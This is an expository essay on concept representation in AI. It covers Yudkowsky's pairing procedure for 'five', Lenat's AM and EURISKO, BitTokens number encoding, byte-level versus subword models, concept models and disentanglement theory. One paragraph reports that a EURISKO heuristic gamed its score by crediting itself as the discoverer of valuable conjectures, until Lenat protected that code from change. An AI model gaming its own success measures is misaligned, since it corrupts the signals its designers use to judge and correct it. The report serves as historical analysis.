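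Cojocariu reports that in language models' embeddings, sentences about a particular encounter, such as a dog jumping onto a couch, lie closer together than general statements, such as that dogs are social animals. He interprets this as a trace of the writers' experience, which the model preserves without having had that experience itself. But the pattern fits several views. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, also say that a model is connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text, so they would expect such traces too.

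Researchers could use robots to test Harnad's position in a way that ratings don't allow. They could let a robot learn several hundred categories by handling objects, then describe an unfamiliar object to it using only the names of those categories. If the robot could pick out the object and handle it correctly the first time, that would be what Harnad calls indirect grounding. Comparing it with a similar robot that had learned the same names only from text would show how much the handling contributed.

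## Choosing the level at which to build a representation

The designers of a robot that learns categories by handling objects must decide how much of each category's representation to build in and how much the robot should learn. In 2002, Yudkowsky worked through this choice for the category "five".

### Two ways to give a machine "five"

Yudkowsky's example is a puzzle about strings of letters. A system has to discover what "hcfrb", "yhumd", "exbvb" and "gxqrc" have in common that "zinw", "ndaxfw" and "rvm" lack. The first four all have five letters. A system that can already count will find this easy. Yudkowsky asks how a system that can't count could find the answer when none of its detectors measures the number of letters.

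He proposes a procedure whose steps are also useful for other things:

1. Recall a group that serves as the model for "five", such as five pegs.
2. Pair one peg with one letter.
3. Keep pairing new pegs with new letters until one group runs out. Never use the same peg or letter twice.
4. If neither group has anything left over, label the string "five".

With "hcfrb", the pegs and letters run out together. The string "zinw" leaves one peg over, and "ndaxfw" leaves one letter over. The procedure involves no counting and works equally well on crates, sounds or groups of crates.

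Changing the last step gives related concepts:

| Pegs left over | Letters left over | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Exactly five |
| Allowed | None | At most five |
| None | Allowed | At least five |
| None | One or more | More than five |

Yudkowsky's text swaps the conditions for "at most" and "at least", but the slip doesn't affect his argument. If the system compares two groups directly, without the remembered pegs, it gets the concept "the same number as". Because this is simpler than "five", Yudkowsky thinks a system should learn it first, from tasks such as putting four pegs in four holes. Small steps also make mistakes easier to trace. If a system tried to learn "five" all at once and then mislabelled a group, it couldn't trace the error to using a peg twice or to stopping too early.

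Alternatively, a programmer could write a detector that counts the billiard balls in view and outputs a different label for each total. This would be much faster, but Yudkowsky objects that the resulting concept would be opaque, meaning that the system couldn't split it into parts. To turn "five" into "at most five", someone would have to change the detector's code, and most random changes would break it. The concept would also be isolated, because the system would lack the related concepts, such as one-to-one pairing, that it would otherwise have learned along the way.

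The detector also covers only the cases its programmer thought of. A detector written to count balls can't count groups of balls, sounds or the system's own thoughts. Each extension is easy to write, but the programmer would always need to write more, which is the common-sense problem again.

Yudkowsky's charge of opacity is right if the detector outputs an arbitrary label. But if it outputs 00000101, an ordinary circuit can compare that byte with any other, so the system can test for "at most five" without any change to the detector. Even with a structured output code, the programmer has still decided what counts as a thing in the input.

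The pairing procedure has weaknesses too. It needs a remembered group for every number, and as Yudkowsky says, having "five" doesn't give a system "four" or "six". Having "five" doesn't give the system any sums either. He also concedes that pairing takes far more computation, and that "five" is a poor example, since his argument is about concepts that designers forget and hardly any designer would forget about numbers.

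### AM, EURISKO and the size of the pieces

Yudkowsky's preference for concepts with parts draws on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who wrote a program called AM in the 1970s. AM explored mathematics by modifying the definitions of its concepts. Each definition was a short LISP program that tested whether an item was an example of the concept. The test for "set of sets" checked whether the item was a set and all its elements were sets. When AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

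In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring short LISP programs, and that it succeeded because LISP has deep roots in mathematics. Many useful mathematical ideas have short definitions in LISP, so a small change to one often produces another. LISP's designers had therefore done part of AM's work in advance. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown say this raises the question of "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries.

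Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, accepts this explanation but considers it incomplete. In his account, AM arrived at numbers by searching for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size, which it tracked with one relation, became equal, which it tracked with another. It did this by replacing every element with the symbol T. A list of thirteen crates and a list of thirteen votes both became thirteen Ts, so AM had in effect reinvented tally marks.

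Lenat renamed these lists of Ts "numbers". Joining two of the lists adds the numbers they represent, so the structure justifies a name that could otherwise look like one of McDermott's wishful mnemonics. Lenat attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because he had given the program collections in which repeated items count separately, a natural representation for arithmetic.

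Haase thinks AM's new concepts mattered at least as much as LISP did. Multiplication was only one step away from AM's starting definitions, so an exhaustive search would have found it eventually. Concepts such as number helped AM identify which results were interesting. But he criticises the operation that produced numbers for not recording that it had sorted lists into groups of equal size, so no other part of AM could examine or reuse that fact. This is much like Yudkowsky's charge of opacity, and it shows that a program's own discoveries can also be opaque to it.

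As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, changing them stopped producing much of value. Lenat had more trouble with AM's successor, EURISKO, which was also supposed to improve its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, and many of these parts were over a page of code. Changing them almost always made them useless.

Lenat solved this by dividing the blocks into many named slots. For example, many rules ended by printing something, so he created a slot for final printing and moved those commands into it. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics again. The program also learned to propose slots of its own. Lenat acknowledges some circularity, because he drew his conditions for success from the same runs he used them to explain.

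Making everything in EURISKO open to change caused a different problem. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually discovered this and had to put a small part of the code where the program couldn't modify it. A system that can rewrite its own concepts therefore still needs some parts it can't rewrite, especially those that measure its success.

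### Giving a language model the bits

Designers of language models also have to choose whether to build in a representation of numbers or let the model learn one. Kreitner and colleagues tested several leading models from 2025 on calculations with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications exactly right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, but with maximal reasoning it wrote an average of 8,749 tokens per problem.

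Models can also call a calculator, which gives correct answers if the model sets up the problem properly. Kreitner and colleagues regard both long reasoning and calculators as crutches. They wanted a network to calculate within its own layers, so they designed BitTokens, an encoding that represents each number as a single token whose vector contains the number's bits.

BitTokens uses IEEE 754, the standard computer format for numbers that may have a fractional part. The format has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent of a power of two, and 52 for the significand, a number between 1 and 2 that is multiplied by that power. For example, 13 is 1.625 × 2³. The sign bit is 0 because 13 is positive. The format adds 1,023 to the exponent, so the 3 becomes 1,026, or 10000000010 in binary. The computer leaves out the 1 before the point and stores .625 as 101 followed by 49 zeros.

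Each bit becomes an entry of 1 or −1 in the token's vector. BitTokens also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, here 1/13, to make division easier. It then adds a learned vector that marks the token as a number. To output a number, the network produces a probability for each of the 64 bits, and the decoder turns every probability above 0.5 into a 1.

In this format, a network can multiply 13 by 6 by adding exponents and multiplying significands. Thirteen is 1.625 × 2³ and six is 1.5 × 2², so the product is 2.4375 × 2⁵, or 78. To add the numbers, the network first has to give them the same exponent. Six becomes 0.75 × 2³, and the sum is 2.375 × 2³, or 19.

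Kreitner and colleagues list nine requirements for a good number encoding. They compare BitTokens with xVal, which multiplies one learned vector by the number's value, and FoNE, which represents the number with sines and cosines whose periods are based on powers of ten.

| Requirement | Meaning | Codes that fall short, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Token efficiency | Every number takes one token | |
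| Uniqueness | Each value has exactly one encoding | |
| Structure | The encoding reflects order and distance | |
| Scale invariance | The code covers the desired sizes and precisions | xVal |
| Normalization | The information survives when the network rescales its vectors | |
| Numerical stability | The code works when the network rounds its activations heavily | xVal |
| Continuity | Small changes in value change the encoding smoothly | BitTokens, in part |
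| Robustness | The decoder can recover the number despite noise | |
| Arithmetic | A network can learn the main operations on the vehicles | xVal and FoNE |

The paper overstates how much structure BitTokens have. The numbers 8 and 9 differ in one of their 64 bits, but so do 8 and 16, because doubling a number adds one to its exponent.

To compare the codes, the researchers trained small networks with 117 million parameters on several tasks at once. The table shows how often each network gave exactly the right answer.

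| Task | Up to three digits per token | One digit per token | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 0.2% | 76.7% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 98.2% |
| Sorting a short list | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 99.8% |

BitTokens also used fewer tokens, about 8 in total for a multiplication, compared with 50 for one digit per token. The result for xVal is less informative because xVal needed a logarithmic scale to cover such a wide range of numbers.

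FoNE's clocks have the simplest rule for addition of any code here, with no carries. Surprisingly, the network that used them was worse at adding than the networks that read ordinary digits. Even when a code allows a simple rule, training may not find it.

BitTokens also depended heavily on the order of the training problems. The researchers normally gave the networks easy problems before harder ones. Without this ordering, the BitTokens network's multiplication score, roughly the share of leading digits it gets right, fell from 0.99 to 0.39. Removing the reciprocal had a similar effect on a network trained only on division, lowering its score from 0.995 to 0.351. By including the reciprocal, the designers had already done a hard part of division for the network.

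Calculations with several steps were harder. In networks trained on one task each, BitTokens scored 0.53 for finding the mean of a list, compared with 0.97 for one digit per token. It was also slightly worse than digit tokens for powers and standard deviations. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that digit tokens do better here because the network runs once for every digit it writes, and can use the earlier digits to work out the later ones. With BitTokens, the network has to finish the calculation in one pass through its layers.

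BitTokens therefore gives the network numbers with parts it can use, but the network still has to learn how to add, when to add and what the numbers are about. The code is also somewhat narrow, like Yudkowsky's ball counter, because it finds numbers in the text with a fixed search pattern that doesn't recognise scientific notation as a single number. The researchers haven't tested the code in a large language model, so it is unclear how well the results would carry over.

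### Subwords or bytes

Most language models read subword tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model that receives "thirteen" as one token does not receive the word's eight letters separately, so it has to learn the spelling from other text.

A byte-level model reads the bytes of the text instead, so it receives the letters of "thirteen" one at a time. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard byte encoding for text acts as a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 256 items, so calling these models tokeniser-free, as people sometimes do, is not quite accurate. Unlike BitTokens, byte-level models usually hide the bits from the network, which looks up a learned vector for each byte. The input shows that "13" has two characters, but not that the byte for "3" ends in 0011.

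The main drawback of using bytes is that they make sequences longer. A subword token typically covers about four bytes, so a byte-level model has about four times as many positions to process. Many designs reduce this work by combining bytes into patches, running the largest part of the network on the patches, and then turning the results back into bytes.

Minixhofer and colleagues used this design to convert Olmo 3, a subword model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte-level model called Bolmo. They first trained new input and output layers to imitate the old tokeniser while keeping the main network fixed, then trained the whole model. The second stage used 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number typically used in training. Bolmo was much better than Olmo 3 at answering questions about characters and slightly better at code, but worse at mathematics.

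Access to bytes doesn't explain all of Bolmo's advantage. Three earlier byte-level models of similar size did no better than Olmo 3 on the character questions. Bolmo's training data included exercises in manipulating characters, which probably helped. But Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo after further training on the same data, so the change of input seems to have helped too. Bolmo also kept the old subword embeddings as an extra input, so it doesn't work from bytes alone.

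In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained subword models and byte-level models without patches, all from scratch. The byte-level models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than those given the same amount of computation. Much of the byte-level models' advantage seems to come from the extra computation on longer sequences, because subword models that ran their layers four times closed most of the gap.

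Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) matched training data most closely, in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. They trained a byte-patch model and a subword model on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, with almost the same amount of computing. The subword model predicted text, code and mathematics better. Both models were small, each was trained only once, and the byte-patch model used fixed patches of four bytes. Such patches may be a handicap, because the same word is divided differently depending on where it starts.

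| Comparison | Character tasks, byte-level and subword | Where the byte-level model did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Minixhofer and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 78.6% and 56.9% | Mathematics: 48.9% against 55.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion | 99.9% and 80.8% | Predicting text with equal computing |
| Maliyawala and Lisal, 350 million | 53.7% and 40.0% | Predicting text, by about 5%; recalling facts: 7.0% against 16.5% |

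The percentages come from different tests and training methods, so they are only comparable within a row. Even so, bytes consistently help with spelling, and subwords are more efficient for most other purposes. The measurements are sensitive to the test setup, though. When Maliyawala and Lisal scored the subword model on longer passages than it had seen in training, its result on code got so much worse that the byte-level model appeared better.

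Wang and colleagues also found that a byte-level model can develop something like words by itself. They asked a model to copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. As the model wrote each letter, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions in the original string, mostly near the ends of words. This suggested that the model had gathered information about each word at those positions.

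To test this, the researchers divided text into short spans and replaced the vectors in each span with their average. They ran seven of the model's 28 layers on these averages, then returned to single bytes. The model did almost as well as before on several tasks, without further training. The same treatment badly damaged a subword model's performance. So the later layers of the byte-level model could work with units larger than bytes, even though it had no tokeniser.

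The designers gave the model a little help. During the first 30% of training it predicted groups of four bytes, and throughout training it received extra vectors for common byte sequences. But neither aid marked where words end.

### Models that work with concepts directly

Some designers have instead given networks larger units. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes Meta's Large Concept Models, which turn whole sentences into vectors and predict at that level. In a successor called ConceptLM, one part of the network predicts a code for the next stretch of text, and another uses this prediction to choose the individual tokens. The network learns its own vocabulary of codes.

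The gains so far are small. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, adding concept layers raised the average benchmark score by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Adding six concept layers helped more than adding ten. The advantage in predicting text grew with the length of the training passages, which makes sense because the concept layers work on a shortened sequence.

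"Concept" is also a rather ambitious word for a sentence vector, because a larger unit isn't necessarily more abstract. A vector for "Thirteen crates arrived on Friday" covers more text than a token does, but it isn't a category that the system can apply to new cases. The concept "thirteen" is only one part of what the sentence means, and it has to be usable in many other sentences.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use categories that people choose. To identify a bird, for example, the network first predicts properties such as wing colour and beak shape, then names the species using only those predictions. If it gets the wing colour wrong, an expert can correct that prediction, which may change the species it names. This makes the model easier to inspect and repair than one that identifies the species directly from the picture.

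But someone has to choose the properties and label many examples of each. If the list leaves out something that distinguishes two species, the model either confuses them or uses information outside the list. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the second can happen when the properties are numerical scores, because small differences between scores can carry information unrelated to their names. The score for "red wings" may also encode something about the background, for example. As with Yudkowsky's ball counter, the designers have named a concept without fully controlling what the model represents under that name.

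### What unlabelled data can't settle

Researchers call a representation disentangled if it stores each independent factor in the data, such as the size or brightness of a crate, in a separate place. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a program draws crates using two independent numbers, a for size and b for brightness, and both follow the standard bell curve. Now define two new numbers:

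u = (a + b)/√2

v = (a − b)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could start from u and v, work out a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, and draw the same crate. In that program, changing either u or v would change both the crate's size and its brightness. But the two programs would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell from the pictures alone which pair a program had started from.

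Locatello and colleagues proved this for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. If z is the list of factors, there are infinitely many reversible functions f such that

f(z) has the same distribution as z, and ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j.

The second condition means every new factor depends on every old one. The researchers also trained over 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random starting values and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

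Unsupervised learning can still be useful despite the theorem. The mixed numbers u and v contain all the information in a and b, so a network could use them to recognise crates. But they make it hard to change only the size of a crate, or to check whether a decision depended on its brightness.

Designers can supply the missing assumptions by labeling a few examples or by providing pairs of pictures in which only one factor changes. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. Action can help too, because a robot that moves a crate changes the crate's position but not its size. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's proposal that a system should learn each concept by solving a task that requires it, rather than by looking for patterns in images someone shows it.

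### How the 2002 advice has held up

Yudkowsky's most specific recommendation was that designers build the sensory modalities and let the system learn concepts on top of them. Building the modalities proved unnecessary, since language models have learned many intermediate structures from text alone. The word-like units in the byte-level model are an especially clear example, because designers normally supply that level. Yudkowsky's own design never produced a working general intelligence, so it is hard to say what building the modalities would have added.

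He was also wrong to expect that each higher layer would need some design of its own. Training a large network to predict text has produced several levels at once. Designers still choose the input code, the architecture and the training task, but they don't have to specify what each layer should represent.

His advice to let systems learn their concepts has held up much better. Modern language models learn theirs, and they handle far more unforeseen problems than any program with hand-written concepts did. His warning about names without structure has also held up, although structure hidden by the input is less of an obstacle than he thought. A subword model can learn much about spelling, and a model with arbitrary number tokens can learn to add. Exposing the structure makes this learning faster or more accurate, as BitTokens does for multiplication.

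This suggests that designed codes are most useful where people already know the exact structure and it rarely changes. Arithmetic meets both conditions, and spelling largely does too. Concepts such as "butterfly" don't, and attempts to choose units for them in advance have brought smaller gains or required a lot of labelling.

The advice about concepts with parts has a mixed record. AM and EURISKO needed short pieces of code because they changed definitions by replacing one piece with another, and most replacements in a long program break it. Training a neural network avoids this problem by making tiny adjustments to millions of numbers, in directions calculated to reduce the error. A network's concepts can therefore improve without being divided into neat parts.

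But a network can't easily make a small change to one of its concepts to get a useful new one, as Yudkowsky wanted to do with "five". It can't inspect its connections and relax the condition about leftover pegs. It can, however, write the pairing procedure as a program and change one line to test for "at most five". In systems built on language models, the easily modified representations are often in the text and code that the network writes, while the network's own concepts remain about as opaque to it as the ball counter would have been.
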